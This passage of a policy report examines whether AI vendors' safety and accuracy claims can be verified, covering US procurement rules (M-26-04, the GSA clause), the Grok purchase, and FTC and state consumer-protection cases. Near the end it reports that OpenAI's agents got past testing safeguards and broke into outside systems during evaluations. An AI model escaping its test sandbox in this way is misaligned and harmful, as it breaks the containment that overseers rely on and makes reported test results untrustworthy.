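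This is a sensible way for San José to use the form. A privacy specialist in one large city described a vendor that gave imperfect but honest answers because it trusted the city not to use them against it. But the evidence comes from interviews with people involved in the coalition, and the researchers did not measure how often follow-up questions produced better information. Vendors that expect their written answers to become public may also give their fullest answers in meetings, and a county would find it hard to rely on those later unless it put them in the contract.

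The advice also assumes that the buyer has someone who can hold the conversation. Nearly 90% of Pennsylvania's 2,555 municipalities have fewer than 10,000 residents, and a few employees there may handle everything from purchasing to payroll. *AI Reached Local Governments Before Policy Did* (Silva, Schwanke and Ruff, 2026) surveyed 35 people, mostly senior staff in small Pennsylvania municipalities. Half named a lack of staff expertise as the biggest barrier to using AI responsibly, and most had no policy on generative AI. More than a quarter used free personal accounts for work, which bypasses purchasing. The survey's sample is small and self-selected, so its percentages are only a rough guide.

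A completed FactSheet could do some harm to a township in this position, because an official who files it may feel that the township has checked the product when it has only collected the vendor's description. State rules often don't fill the gap. According to Jones Walker's *AI In City Hall* (2026), a law firm's guide, Maryland, Connecticut, Kentucky, California and Washington direct their rules on government AI mainly at state agencies, and those rules do not automatically bind local governments. Texas, by contrast, requires local governments to adopt minimum standards for managing the risks of certain AI systems.

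A township could require vendors to state the version tested, the number of test cases and the result. Staff could apply this rule without technical knowledge, as the IT director did in rejecting a "proprietary" answer. But the rule would work only if the vendor wanted the sale enough to comply, and a township has far less bargaining power than the federal government, which can set its own contract terms. A vendor could also comply by giving precise figures from an easy test.

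Small governments can also share the work of evaluating AI tools. In New York, county staff can read and submit evaluations on a common platform, which had 85 users in 32 of the state's 62 counties by July 2026, according to CAI (2026), the services firm that launched it with the state's association of counties. The platform had 20 tools available for evaluation and 20 completed county evaluations, an average of one per tool, so a county may find only one evaluation of a tool, or none. CAI does not say in its announcement whether the counties tested the tools or scored what vendors had told them. If they scored what vendors had told them, sharing the evaluations would spread the vendors' claims without checking them.

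Georgia has instead published a guide for cities and counties, particularly those without AI teams (Quinlan, 2026, *Georgia Technology Authority unveils AI playbook for state’s local governments*). Respondents to the Pennsylvania survey ranked written guidance well below live sessions with staff from similar governments, so the guide may not be enough.

Neither approach includes a common test. Johnson and colleagues call for standard benchmarks for public-sector tasks and suggest exploring third-party certification. If several counties agreed on 300 questions about housing benefits and their correct answers, every vendor could run its product on the same questions. An official with no training in statistics could then compare the scores. The counties would have to keep some questions secret, or vendors could tune their products to the test.

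## Disclosure terms for selling language models to national governments

The US federal government has more bargaining power than a township. Since December 2025, the Office of Management and Budget has told agencies to request a model card, system card or data card whenever they buy a large language model. But the policy is mainly about political neutrality, and the contract terms that followed are mainly about government data. Neither requires vendors to prove that their safety claims are true.

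### The executive order of July 2025

President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), on 23 July 2025. It requires agencies to buy only language models developed according to two "Unbiased AI Principles". The truth-seeking principle requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The ideological neutrality principle requires it to be a nonpartisan tool, and developers may not intentionally build partisan judgements into its answers unless the user prompts those judgements or can readily see them.

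Trump's main complaint was about diversity, equity and inclusion. One of his examples was an AI model that changed the race or sex of the Pope and Vikings in its images. The order does not mention biological weapons, cyberattacks or self-harm.

A vendor can meet the neutrality principle partly through disclosure. The order required the budget office to let vendors be open about ideological judgements by releasing a model's system prompt, specifications or evaluations. It also required the office to avoid demanding model weights (the numbers a model learns in training) where practicable. Vendors have no similar way to meet the truth-seeking principle. If a vendor breaks the contract and does not fix the problem within a reasonable period, the agency can terminate the contract and charge the vendor for removing the model.

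### What agencies must request under M-26-04

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued its instructions on 11 December 2025 in a memorandum numbered M-26-04. OMB's director, Russell Vought (2025), in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, listed four things that agencies must request in every solicitation for a large language model:

- an acceptable use policy, which separates appropriate uses of the product from inappropriate ones;
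- "model, system, and/or data cards", which often summarise the training process, the risks the developer identified, its steps to reduce them, and benchmark scores;
- resources for users, such as tutorials and developer guides;
- a way for users to report outputs that violate the two principles, which can be a general inbox.

The second item makes system cards part of federal purchasing, but Vought set no minimum content for them. He noted that vendors rarely produce all three types of card, and the words "and/or" suggest that one type is enough. A data card might contain no safety results. The brief card that Google first published for Gemini 2.5 Pro would also have met the request.

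Agencies must obtain enough information to decide whether a model complies with the two principles. If the four items are not enough, agencies may ask for more, and Vought suggested what to ask for.

| Area | What an agency may also request |
| --- | --- |
| Training and instructions | Steps that affect factual accuracy; system prompts; the types of output that filters block; red teaming for bias; any training outside the United States; changes made to comply with foreign rules |
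| Evaluations | Results and methods of the vendor's bias tests; scores for bias, helpfulness, honesty or accuracy on ambiguous and straightforward questions |
| Controls for the buyer | Adjustable instructions and filters; tools for comparing models or outputs; features that show the sources of an answer |
| Changes by a reseller | Filters, system prompts, fine-tuning and other controls that the vendor added to another company's model |

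The last row would help with a vendor like Larkfield, an invented company that sells a chatbot built on someone else's model. Vought acknowledged that a reseller may have little to disclose unless the developer cooperates. He also told agencies to consider requiring updated disclosures when a vendor adds new AI features.

The memo covers any language model an agency buys, except for national security systems, where Vought only encouraged agencies to follow it. Agencies don't have to apply it to models they obtain under a free, open-source licence, but they should still check those models. They should add the new terms to existing contracts where practicable, and at the latest before exercising an option to extend. Hickok (2026), in the online publication Lawfare, criticised the memo for allowing vendors to evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts. The first criticism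 is hard to dispute, because the memo lets an agency rely entirely on the vendor's documents and tests.

Vought also advised agencies to label the relevant requirements as material to eligibility and payment, wording that could matter in a False Claims Act suit. The memo expires in December 2027 unless OMB extends it.

### The drafts and the final clause

The General Services Administration (GSA) negotiates contracts that other agencies use, so its standard terms apply across much of the government. It published a draft AI procurement clause, 552.239-7001, on 6 March 2026. After companies objected, it extended the comment period to 3 April and decided not to add the clause to its main purchasing schedule in the next update, according to Mondaq's *GSA Delays Rollout Of AI Procurement Terms And Conditions* (2026). GSA proposed a revised draft on 17 June.

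The March draft, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), is nine pages long. Two law firm alerts, Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) and Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (2026), describe what changed in June.

| Subject | March draft | June draft |
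| --- | --- | --- |
| Scope | AI of any kind that a contractor supplies to the government or uses in its work under the contract | Large language models that process government data |
| Documentation | Existing documents on request, including system cards, methods of testing for bias, known limitations and performance figures | Documentation duties remain, with an exemption for trade secrets |
| Trade secrets | The vendor hands documents over, and the government keeps them confidential unless the law requires disclosure | The vendor can withhold them |
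| Truth and neutrality | "Commercial efforts" to ensure both | A duty to ensure both |
| Termination for cause | No notice period; the vendor pays reasonable removal costs if it broke the two principles | Written notice and a chance to fix the problem; a cap on removal costs |

The change on trade secrets matters most for safety claims. Under the March draft, an official could have read a confidential account of how a vendor tested its product. The June exemption would let a vendor withhold its test methods as trade secrets, and local vendors had already refused to answer questions on similar grounds.

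The March draft also barred an AI system from refusing a request because of the vendor's "discretionary policies", though it did not require the vendor to retrain the model. *GSA's New AI Clause* (Mondaq, 2026) describes this as a ban on vendors' safety restrictions and compares it with the Pentagon's earlier demand that one vendor accept "any lawful use" of its model. When the vendor refused, the government designated it a supply chain risk.

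A ban on such refusals could have made system cards less accurate for government buyers. If a vendor had to switch off its filters for an agency, the card's results for the filtered product would no longer describe what the agency was using. The ban was part of a broad licence to use a system "for any lawful Government purpose", which GSA withdrew in June.

GSA issued the final version of the clause on 28 September 2026, and MeriTalk's *GSA's New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect* reports that it came into force on 19 October. It is a class deviation, a standing departure from GSA's own purchasing regulation that contracting officers can use immediately, although Mondaq's headline, *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026), calls it a final rule. GSA plans formal rulemaking later, with another round of public comment. Until then, according to FedScoop's *GSA issued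 an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, the clause remains GSA policy unless the agency rescinds it.

The final clause is narrower than either draft. It applies only if the government is buying a system in which a language model is a material feature, and only if government data goes directly into the model or comes out of it. If Larkfield sold its housing chatbot to a federal agency, the clause would cover the chatbot but not normally a language model that Larkfield's staff used to draft invoices.

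GSA also removed most of the wording on unbiased AI. A contractor must now use "reasonable efforts" to design, train and configure a model that prioritises accuracy and objectivity and acknowledges uncertainty, but the clause no longer bans partisan judgements. Under M-26-04, agencies must still include both the truth-seeking and neutrality principles in their contracts. An agency that relied on the clause alone would probably cover only truth-seeking.

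GSA's June draft let the government suspend a system until the vendor fixed its performance, whereas the final clause allows suspension at any time. The final clause also caps the vendor's liability for removal costs at 25% of the affected order if the government terminates for cause. On a $400,000 order the cap is $100,000, so if removing the product cost $250,000, the agency would pay the other $150,000.

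### Data, neutrality and safety tests

Rules on government data take up much more of these texts than rules on safety. The final clause restricts where a contractor may store and process government data and generally forbids using it to train models. The contractor must keep the data separate from other customers' data and delete it when the contract ends. It must also report within 72 hours any security incident that may affect the data, and send daily updates until it resolves the incident. An inspector can check most of these duties against a log or a server's location.

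The word "safety" appears twice in the nine pages of the March draft and once in M-26-04, where it describes filters. M-26-04 calls for red teaming only in connection with bias. It does not call for dangerous-capability evaluations, tests of prompt injection, elicitation methods or the exact version tested. A system card may include some of this information, but only if the developer chose to disclose it. M-26-04 does not prohibit agencies from asking for more. Vought noted that agencies can use vendors' disclosures more broadly when comparing bids if the solicitation lists the relevant criteria. An agency could therefore, but need not, award points for safety test results.

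Two terms in the final clause could do more for safety than the request for a model card. One requires contractors to tell the government within seven days about any material change that weakens a model's safety guardrails, increases its bias or makes it less truthful. If an agency had been using Claude Fable 5 under this clause when Anthropic loosened the model's biology safeguards in August 2026, the contractor would probably have had to report the change. Because the term covers changes to the product, it would not clearly require a report if outsiders found a new way around unchanged safeguards.

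Resellers may also struggle to meet the duty. Legal 500's *GSA's New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) points out that a contractor building on a commercial model may depend on the developer to tell it about changes. Mondaq described a hypothetical case under the March draft in which a company with 200 employees would be responsible for its AI supplier's compliance but could not negotiate the supplier's click-through agreement. The final clause requires contractors to vet any subcontractor that handles government data, but they can do so partly by collecting written assurances from the subcontractor.

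The government also has the right to run its own automated tests for bias, truthfulness, safety and anything else it chooses. The March draft applied this right to the system "as deployed and configured for government users", so the results would describe the version in use. The draft would also have let GSA keep its test questions secret.

A right to test is useful only if agencies exercise it, and neither the March draft nor M-26-04 requires the government to test a model before buying it or to publish the results. Automated tests would probably detect a chatbot that often misstates eligibility rules, but they can't replace human uplift trials or skilled red teaming.

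### Whether anyone can verify "truthful" and "unbiased"

Some parts of the truth-seeking principle are easy to test. An agency can ask a model 500 questions with agreed answers and count its mistakes, then ask questions that the evidence cannot settle and count how often its answers express uncertainty. But if the model answers 475 of the 500 correctly, the agency still cannot tell whether it complies, because neither the order nor the memo sets a pass mark. Read literally, "shall be truthful" would rule out every current language model, because they all make some factual mistakes.

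Testers usually check for neutrality by comparison. Vought gives the example of prompt pairs on political topics, which make the same request from opposing sides so that testers can compare the answers. Suppose a model refuses only the left-leaning request in 12 of 200 pairs and only the right-leaning request in four. A model with no leaning would produce a split at least that uneven, in either direction, about 8% of the time, so the agency would need more pairs before it could draw a conclusion.

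More pairs would not solve the problem of choosing them. Comparing an essay for a tax rise with an essay against one is reasonable, because people can defend either position. Comparing an essay that says vaccines cause autism with one that says they do not would penalise a model for being accurate. The two principles can conflict, so someone has to decide which disagreements are about values and which are about facts. A politically appointed official and a university researcher might draw that line differently and reach different verdicts on the same model, even if both test it carefully.

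Intent is even harder to establish. The order forbids developers from *intentionally* encoding partisan judgements, but training data could skew a model's answers without anyone intending it. Investigators would need internal instructions and training records, and M-26-04 makes even requesting the system prompt optional.

The final clause avoids some of these difficulties by requiring only reasonable efforts at accuracy. An agency can check those efforts against a vendor's records, and one wrong answer no longer puts the vendor in breach. But a vendor could meet this requirement and still deliver an inaccurate product. A buyer would learn more from a narrower claim, such as "this version answered 475 of 500 questions about benefits correctly".

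### The federal purchase of Grok

Agencies started buying Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, before OMB issued its guidance. On 8 July 2025 Grok posted antisemitic messages on the social network X, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". The next day xAI released Grok 4 without a system card. On 14 July the Defense Department announced a contract with xAI worth up to $200 million. The department made similar agreements with other leading developers.

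xAI published a model card for Grok 4 on 20 August, 42 days after the release. The Defense Department had therefore signed before a public card existed. GSA had less excuse for not knowing what xAI had tested, because the card was five weeks old when GSA announced on 25 September that federal agencies could buy Grok for 42 cents each.

When GSA added Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT to its purchasing schedule in August, GSA official Josh Gruenbaum said the agency was focused on models that prioritise "truthfulness, accuracy, transparency, and freedom from ideological bias", according to FedScoop's *Anthropic, Google and OpenAI land GSA contract for governmentwide use*. Grok's posts in July raised obvious doubts about whether the model met that description.

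xAI apologised for the posts. It blamed a change to the code that supplied instructions to the bot on X, and said the underlying language model was not the cause. If that is right, the posts don't show that a government version of Grok would behave in the same way. But a few lines of instructions had changed the product's behaviour, so an agency would need to see the instructions in its own version and test that version after each change.

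The consumer group Public Citizen and its allies wrote to OMB in August 2025 to ask it to bar Grok from federal use, arguing that Grok's record was incompatible with the administration's own demand for truthful and neutral AI. They wrote again in February 2026, after people on X had used Grok to make sexualised images of women and children without consent. By then xAI had restricted the image tool, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had announced in January, during the controversy, that Grok would go onto Pentagon networks.

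In the February letter, the groups said OMB had still not told agencies to stop using Grok. They also asked OMB to state publicly whether anyone had evaluated Grok against the executive order. The request suggests that no agency had published such an evaluation in the nearly seven months since the Defense Department's contract, though an unpublished one may exist.

M-26-04 would probably not have blocked the purchase. xAI could have met the minimum request by supplying the Grok 4 card, an acceptable use policy, a developer guide and an email address. To learn more about the July failure, an agency would have had to ask for system prompts and bias tests, which the memo lists as optional. The Pentagon could also have treated some of its uses as national security systems, which the memo exempts.

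### British and European terms

In Britain, the Cabinet Office's procurement note PPN 017 (2025) gives central government buyers sample questions about whether a bidder used AI to write its tender and whether it will use AI to deliver the service. Buyers don't have to ask these questions, which are much less detailed than the American FactSheet. Departments have a separate duty, under the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, to publish records of AI tools that deal directly with the public or significantly influence decisions about people. They were slow to comply, and the House of Commons Public Accounts Committee reported in March 2025 that the government's website had only 33 records that January. A record can include information about a supplier's product, but the department writes it, usually after choosing the product, so it does little to help the official judging the bid.

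A network of public buyers supported by the European Commission published updated model contract clauses for AI in March 2025. The version for high-risk systems would require a supplier to provide technical documentation and instructions, meet agreed levels of accuracy and robustness, and let the buyer audit its compliance. These terms are closer to what an official would need to check a safety claim than anything in M-26-04. But they are voluntary, and their publication doesn't show that public bodies use them or that suppliers comply. The Commission's more recent proposal for a Cloud and AI Development Act would instead set "sovereignty" requirements for cloud companies that sell to the public sector, according to Inside Government Contracts (2026), a law firm's blog.

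## Consumer-protection cases over accuracy and safety claims

Purchasing terms bind only the vendors that sign them, and few require proof of a safety claim. American consumer-protection law applies to sellers regardless of what they have signed. A company that makes factual claims about a product must have evidence for them and must not mislead buyers, though the law does not require it to publish a model card. The best-documented AI case concerns weapon scanners in public schools. In October 2026, eight states sued OpenAI under similar consumer-protection laws, and federal officials demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic.

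### The test for deception

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer-protection agency, enforces a ban on "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". It set out its test for deception in 1983 and later restated it (FTC, 2016). A statement, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers who act reasonably in the circumstances and is material, meaning that it would probably affect what they decide or do. The FTC does not have to prove that the seller intended to mislead.

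When a seller aims a claim at a particular group, the FTC considers how a reasonable member of that group would understand it. If Larkfield, the hypothetical chatbot vendor, advertised to county governments, the FTC would consider how an ordinary purchasing officer, rather than a statistician, would understand its claims.

The FTC also relies on a separate policy on substantiation, which requires a seller to have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before making it. A seller that says "tests prove" something must have tests that prove it. Suppose Larkfield advertises that its chatbot answers 95% of questions correctly but has never measured this. If a later test gives 96%, the claim was true, but Larkfield still broke the rule because buyers reasonably assumed that it had evidence.

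This differs from the laws on frontier safety documents, which penalize false or misleading statements but do not expressly require evidence for each claim.

### What Evolv told schools

Evolv Technologies, a Massachusetts company, makes a walk-through scanner called Express, which uses low-frequency electromagnetic fields to sense the size, shape and composition of concealed objects. When the FTC sued Evolv in November 2024, more than 800 schools in 40 states had the scanners, and school systems made up half of the company's business. Evolv promised that visitors could walk through without stopping or emptying their pockets.

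The FTC's announcement and *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (Ferguson, 2024) describe the case. Ferguson has since become the agency's chairman.

| What Evolv claimed | What the FTC alleged |
| --- | --- |
| Express detects all weapons | It missed weapons in several schools |
| It ignores harmless personal items | It set off alarms for laptops, binders and water bottles |
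| It cuts labour costs by 70% compared with metal detectors | Evolv later said that a more sensitive setting might require extra staff, and advised schools to add conveyor belts |
| "Fully independent" testers had validated it | Evolv helped to design the experiment and to remove negative findings from the report |

The most serious incident took place in Utica, New York, in October 2022, when an attacker stabbed a student with a seven-inch knife that had reportedly passed through a scanner. School officials then made the scanners more sensitive, and the false-alarm rate reached 50%. The district eventually shelved the $3.7 million equipment and bought much cheaper metal detectors, according to Louisville Public Media (2023). The injured student sued the district and others for failing to research Evolv properly before buying.

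Utica's experience shows why Evolv's claims of good detection and few false alarms were hard to satisfy together. Staff can make a scanner more sensitive to catch smaller weapons, but it then flags more laptops. A 2024 Evolv brochure gives alert rates of 5%, 27%, 43% and 60% at four settings. A salesperson could truthfully describe good detection at one setting and few false alarms at another, but a school could not get both at once.

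The allegation about independent testing did not depend on how well the scanner worked. An outside organisation, the National Center for Spectator Sports Safety and Security, had tested Express and produced a report. But Evolv did not tell buyers that it had taken part in the experiment and in editing the report, or that it had sponsored lunches at the center's conferences. A school official who read about "third party validation" would probably have trusted the report less after learning this. IPVM, a research group that covers the security industry, compared the public version with the full results and accused Evolv and the center of concealing that the scanner could not detect test weapons made of certain metals.

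Schools had few other tests to consult. In The Capitol Forum's *Transcript of Conference Call on Evolv Technology*, a researcher who had investigated the company said his team usually buys products on the open market to test them, but that Evolv was the only source of the scanners and would not let the team test one.

Evolv settled without admitting or denying the allegations, so no court decided whether they were true. PYMNTS's *FTC* reports Evolv's reply that the agency had not challenged the fundamental effectiveness of the company's technology. That fairly describes a case about marketing, but the FTC did allege that Express failed to detect guns and knives reliably at average settings.

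### False alarms when weapons are rare

Almost every alarm can be false even when the false-alarm rate is low. In an invented example, 10,000 people enter a building and one of them carries a weapon. The scanner detects 90% of weapons and sounds a false alarm for 5% of people without weapons.

The expected number of real alarms is 1 × 0.9, or 0.9. The expected number of false alarms is 9,999 × 0.05, or about 500. About one alarm in 556 is therefore real. In general, if w is the share of people who carry weapons, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, the chance that an alarm is real is

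d × w / (d × w + f × (1 − w)).

When w is very small, this is close to d × w / f, so halving the false-alarm rate roughly doubles the value of each alarm, while raising detection from 90% to 100% increases it by only about 11%.

At 30 seconds a search, guards would need just over four hours to check the 500 people. Suppose the school raised the sensitivity until the scanner found 99% of weapons and sounded false alarms for half of the visitors. The searches would then take nearly 42 hours, and about one alarm in 5,050 would be real. At the original setting, in a school of 1,000 students with weapons this rare, the scanner would sound about 9,000 alarms over a 180-day year, find about 16 weapons and miss about two.

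A seller could call this scanner "95% accurate" because it gives the right answer for 95% of the people who pass through. But if one person in 10,000 carries a weapon, a switched-off scanner would be right for 99.99% of them. Buyers need separate detection and false-alarm rates, measured at the same setting, and an estimate of how often people carry weapons.

Cera and Koppelman obtained records for Dorchester County, Maryland, through a freedom-of-information request (*Schools Stick With Evolv After FTC Action*). Over seven months the scanners flagged 33,515 possible threats in 145,460 scans, and staff verified 123 as weapons. The scanners therefore flagged 23% of scans, and one alert in 272 led to a weapon. An alert was more likely to lead to a weapon than in the invented example, even though false alarms were far more common, because the scanners found weapons more often, about once in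 every 1,200 scans.

The records cannot show the detection rate, because nobody knows how many weapons went through unnoticed. Measuring the rate requires carrying known weapons through the scanner, as one California district did with help from law enforcement officers before it used the machines. An alarm also helps only if staff act on it. In November 2024, a scanner in a Pittsburgh school flagged a gun, but the school failed to confiscate it.

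### What the order requires of Evolv

A federal court approved the settlement on 5 December 2024. The FTC's *Motion to Approve Proposed Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024) sets out the terms. Evolv may not make misleading claims about ten subjects, including weapons detection, false-alarm rates, labour costs, test results and its use of AI. Before making any claim about them, it must have "Competent and Reliable Evidence" that the claim is true, meaning evidence that qualified people have gathered and evaluated objectively, using methods their profession accepts as accurate. Evolv must also weigh this evidence against all other relevant and reliable evidence, so one favourable test would not be enough if several others contradicted it.

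The order does not define "false alarm" or set a minimum detection rate. But it lists the ability to detect weapons, to ignore harmless items, and to do both at once as separate subjects. Evolv would therefore need evidence for any claim that its system can do both at once, and results from two different settings would not provide it.

The FTC can also check compliance in ways that no law on system cards provides. Evolv had to submit a sworn report after a year, and for ten years it must keep copies of its advertisements for the agency to inspect. FTC staff may pose as customers to hear what Evolv's salespeople say.

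Schools that had signed contracts between April 2022 and June 2023 could also cancel them within 60 days of receiving a notice. This right excluded schools that had first run a pilot of at least 30 days, bought 15 or more scanners, or added scanners more than 45 days after first using them. The order does not explain these exclusions, but presumably such schools had seen enough of the product to judge it for themselves. A pilot lets staff count false alarms, but it is a poor test of detection because they do not notice the weapons that a scanner misses.

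The commissioners disagreed over the cancellation right, although all five had voted for the case. Since the Supreme Court's 2021 ruling in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC*, the agency has been unable to use the provision behind the Evolv suit to recover money for past deception and can get only an injunction against continuing or future violations. *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak* (2024) argued that letting schools out of multi-year contracts rewrote those contracts and was close to a refund. By the FTC's reasoning, Holyoak wrote, the agency could undo a car buyer's extended warranty because a dealer had lied about it, and she doubted that the Supreme Court would agree.

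Ferguson thought the FTC was acting at the limit of its authority but within it. In his view, a company that keeps enforcing a contract it won by deception is still deceiving its customer, and an order to stop enforcing the contract affects only future conduct. Schools would get no refund of what they had already paid. Because Evolv had consented to the order, the court did not have to choose between the two arguments, and another company could still raise Holyoak's objection.

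A buyer can lose a lot of money when a case ends in an injunction instead of a refund. If a district cancelled halfway through a four-year contract at $100,000 a year, it would avoid the remaining $200,000 but would not recover the $200,000 it had spent on a product it might never have bought. Evolv paid no fine, and it said that customers with a right to cancel accounted for about 4% of its annual recurring revenue.

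Few of these schools seemed likely to leave Evolv. Most of the school officials whom Cera and Koppelman interviewed or quoted were satisfied, and some said that Evolv had been open with them about the scanner's limits. An investment firm affiliated with the article's publisher owned Evolv shares at the time, which is a reason for caution about the choice of interviews. Customer satisfaction also cannot establish whether Evolv's claims were true, because customers, like pilot programs, cannot measure how many weapons the scanner misses.

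Evolv's marketing became more careful. In a footnote to a July 2026 brochure, Evolv (2026) attributes its performance claims to internal tests and outside tests that it commissioned, all conducted in controlled environments. It warns that rates vary with the sensitivity setting and that no security system will stop every threat. School officials who read the footnote can now see who paid for the tests, which the FTC had accused Evolv of obscuring. The order probably contributed to the change, though bad publicity and the student's lawsuit also gave Evolv reasons to be careful.

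### "Zero bias" and "severe hallucination rate"

In December 2024 the FTC announced a settlement with IntelliVision, whose facial recognition software lets people unlock home security systems. The company had advertised "zero gender or racial bias" and one of the highest accuracy rates on the market. The FTC alleged that it had no evidence for either claim.

The FTC disputed IntelliVision's claims using scores from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that independently tests facial recognition software and publishes the results, according to Faegre Drinker's *FTC Sends a Reminder to Facial Recognition Tech Companies*. Biometric Update's *IntelliVision censured for misleading biometric accuracy and bias claims by FTC* reports that the FTC also alleged IntelliVision had trained the software on images of about 100,000 people, when its advertising referred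 to "millions of faces".

"Zero bias" is a difficult claim to support because facial recognition can fail in two ways, by rejecting the right person or accepting the wrong one. Suppose the software wrongly rejects 1% of both men and women, but wrongly accepts 0.1% of male strangers and 0.3% of female strangers. It rejects men and women at the same rate, but is three times as likely to mistake a female stranger for a resident of the home. The final order bars IntelliVision from misrepresenting how its software performs for people of different genders, ethnicities and skin tones. A claim about bias therefore has to match measured differences between groups. The FTC's announcement includes no maximum permitted difference, so the company could sell a product with unequal error rates if it described them accurately.

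The Texas attorney general addressed the definition of a metric more directly in a September 2024 settlement with Pieces Technologies, which sells software that drafts clinical notes and summaries of patients' records. At least four large Texas hospitals used the software. Pieces had advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one per 100,000, which the state alleged was probably inaccurate. Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising* reports that Pieces also advertised a "critical" hallucination rate of less than 0.001%. The two rates are equal, so a hospital could not tell from them whether "critical" and "severe" meant different things.

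The phrase "per 100,000" is just as unclear without a unit. Pieces had recently announced that its software had written more than 5.4 million summaries of hospital stays. If the unit was a summary, a rate just under the advertised limit would mean about 54 summaries with a severe error. If the unit was a sentence, and summaries averaged 20 sentences, the same rate would mean about 1,080 severe errors.

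Either version would take a lot of evidence to support. By the 3/n rule, to show a severe-error rate below one in 100,000, a company would need about 300,000 randomly chosen summaries with no severe errors. Reviewing them would take clinicians 25,000 hours at five minutes per summary. A company could save time by having software choose suspicious summaries for review, but then its estimate would depend on how many errors the software overlooked.

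Under the settlement, Pieces must explain clearly in its advertising what its metrics mean. Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI* says that the company can instead have an auditor substantiate them. Texas did not define a severe hallucination or set an acceptable rate. Pieces denied wrongdoing and told the HIPAA Journal that it had stated its rate accurately. The agreement includes no finding on the rate's accuracy, so outsiders still do not know the true rate.

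### The federal demands to OpenAI and Anthropic

Evolv, IntelliVision and Pieces each sold a product for one main purpose, so the meaning of their claims was fairly clear. Developers of general models make many more claims, which officials are only beginning to examine under consumer law. The FTC confirmed in September 2026 that it was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) first reported that the agency sent both companies civil investigative demands, which are compulsory requests for information, on 14 October.

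CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* reports that a spokesperson confirmed the subpoenas but declined to comment further. Details of the subpoenas come from an unnamed person who spoke to Axios. The FTC reportedly wants documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* adds marketing materials to the list and says the agency plans to seek testimony from top executives. By 15 October the FTC had not publicly accused either company of deception, and a subpoena is not a finding that anyone broke the law.

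The combination of marketing and incident records suggests investigators may compare what the companies told customers with what they knew, as the FTC did with Evolv. Ferguson supported that case and has called for the agency to use its existing consumer-protection powers to police AI, according to Holland & Knight (2025). The files could include the test records behind published claims, which outside researchers have been unable to see.

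Some of the incidents happened during the developers' own tests. Engadget reports that OpenAI's AI agents got past testing safeguards several times in 2026 and in some cases broke into outside systems. Some evaluations were therefore less isolated than developers had assumed, which affects the accuracy of system cards as well as security. If a developer wrote that it had tested a model in a sealed environment, but the model could reach the internet, the card would misdescribe the test. The score might also be too high, if the model had found outside help, or might measure something else.

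An honest mistake of this kind could still be deceptive, because the FTC's test does not require intent. Much would depend on how well the developer could substantiate its statement. It would have some evidence if it had checked the isolation before each run, but very little if it had only assumed the isolation was in place. No report on the investigation says that the FTC is pursuing this theory.

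Applying the test to a system card would raise further problems. The FTC's authority over deception covers commercial speech, and a developer could argue that a 200-page technical document is research rather than commercial speech. That argument would be weaker if the developer sent the card to customers or quoted it in an advertisement. The FTC would also have to show that the claim was material to buyers. Someone paying for a chatbot probably cares whether it keeps conversations private or gives a child dangerous advice. A claim that the model cannot help design a novel weapon matters greatly to the public but may not affect that person's decision to subscribe. Consumer law is therefore better suited to everyday harms, which the frontier safety laws mostly leave out, than to the catastrophic risks those laws cover.

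### The states' suits against OpenAI

Also on 14 October, the attorneys general of Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI, each in their own state's courts. Florida had been the first state to sue, in June.

All eight states accuse OpenAI of breaking consumer-protection law by misleading people about ChatGPT's safety, according to the Free Press Journal's *Eight US States Sue OpenAI, Say ChatGPT Is 'Hurting Kids'*. Several complaints allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe for children under 13 while the chatbot pushed minors towards self-harm and other risky behaviour. *OpenAI Sued by 8 States Over ChatGPT Safety Concerns* (Katz, 2026) reports the related allegation that the company misled parents. Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, said that OpenAI claimed ChatGPT was safe while the chatbot gave dangerous medical advice and coached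 people to commit suicide. By mid-October, no court had ruled on these allegations.

Platformer's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) quotes a statement in which OpenAI did not respond to the individual claims. OpenAI said it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections", that no system could be perfect, and that it would continue to add safeguards. In August 2026, it had introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers with stronger protections and parental controls. These improvements might help OpenAI argue that the product is safer now, but they are weak evidence about whether an earlier statement was true when parents read it.

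To prove deception, the states would need to identify what OpenAI told the public and show that it gave a misleading impression. Evidence that ChatGPT harmed someone would not be enough. Much may depend on how courts read the word "safe". If a reasonable parent would take it to mean that the chatbot never encourages self-harm, a few documented conversations could disprove the claim. If it means only that harm is rare, the states would need to show how often harm occurs, because even a chatbot that failed in one conversation in a million would produce 1,000 harmful conversations in a billion. OpenAI could also argue that a general assurance of safety is puffery, though that would be harder if it had said the product was suitable for a particular age group.

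The states are seeking civil penalties and damages as well as product changes, so they could obtain money that the FTC could not get from Evolv. Levy (2026) notes in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* that the suits follow an $18 billion settlement by Meta over children's safety. That case concerned social media, and the sum does not show how strong the claims against OpenAI are.

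### Whether enforcement discourages candour

These cases may add to the legal caution that already leads companies to make vague claims. Pieces published a specific error rate and then had to defend it to a state attorney general. Candid statements can also become evidence. Evolv told schools that its new setting would still miss some knives, and the FTC cited this in its case against the company's earlier marketing. A developer may worry that the FTC will use a full account of a safety incident against it in the same way.

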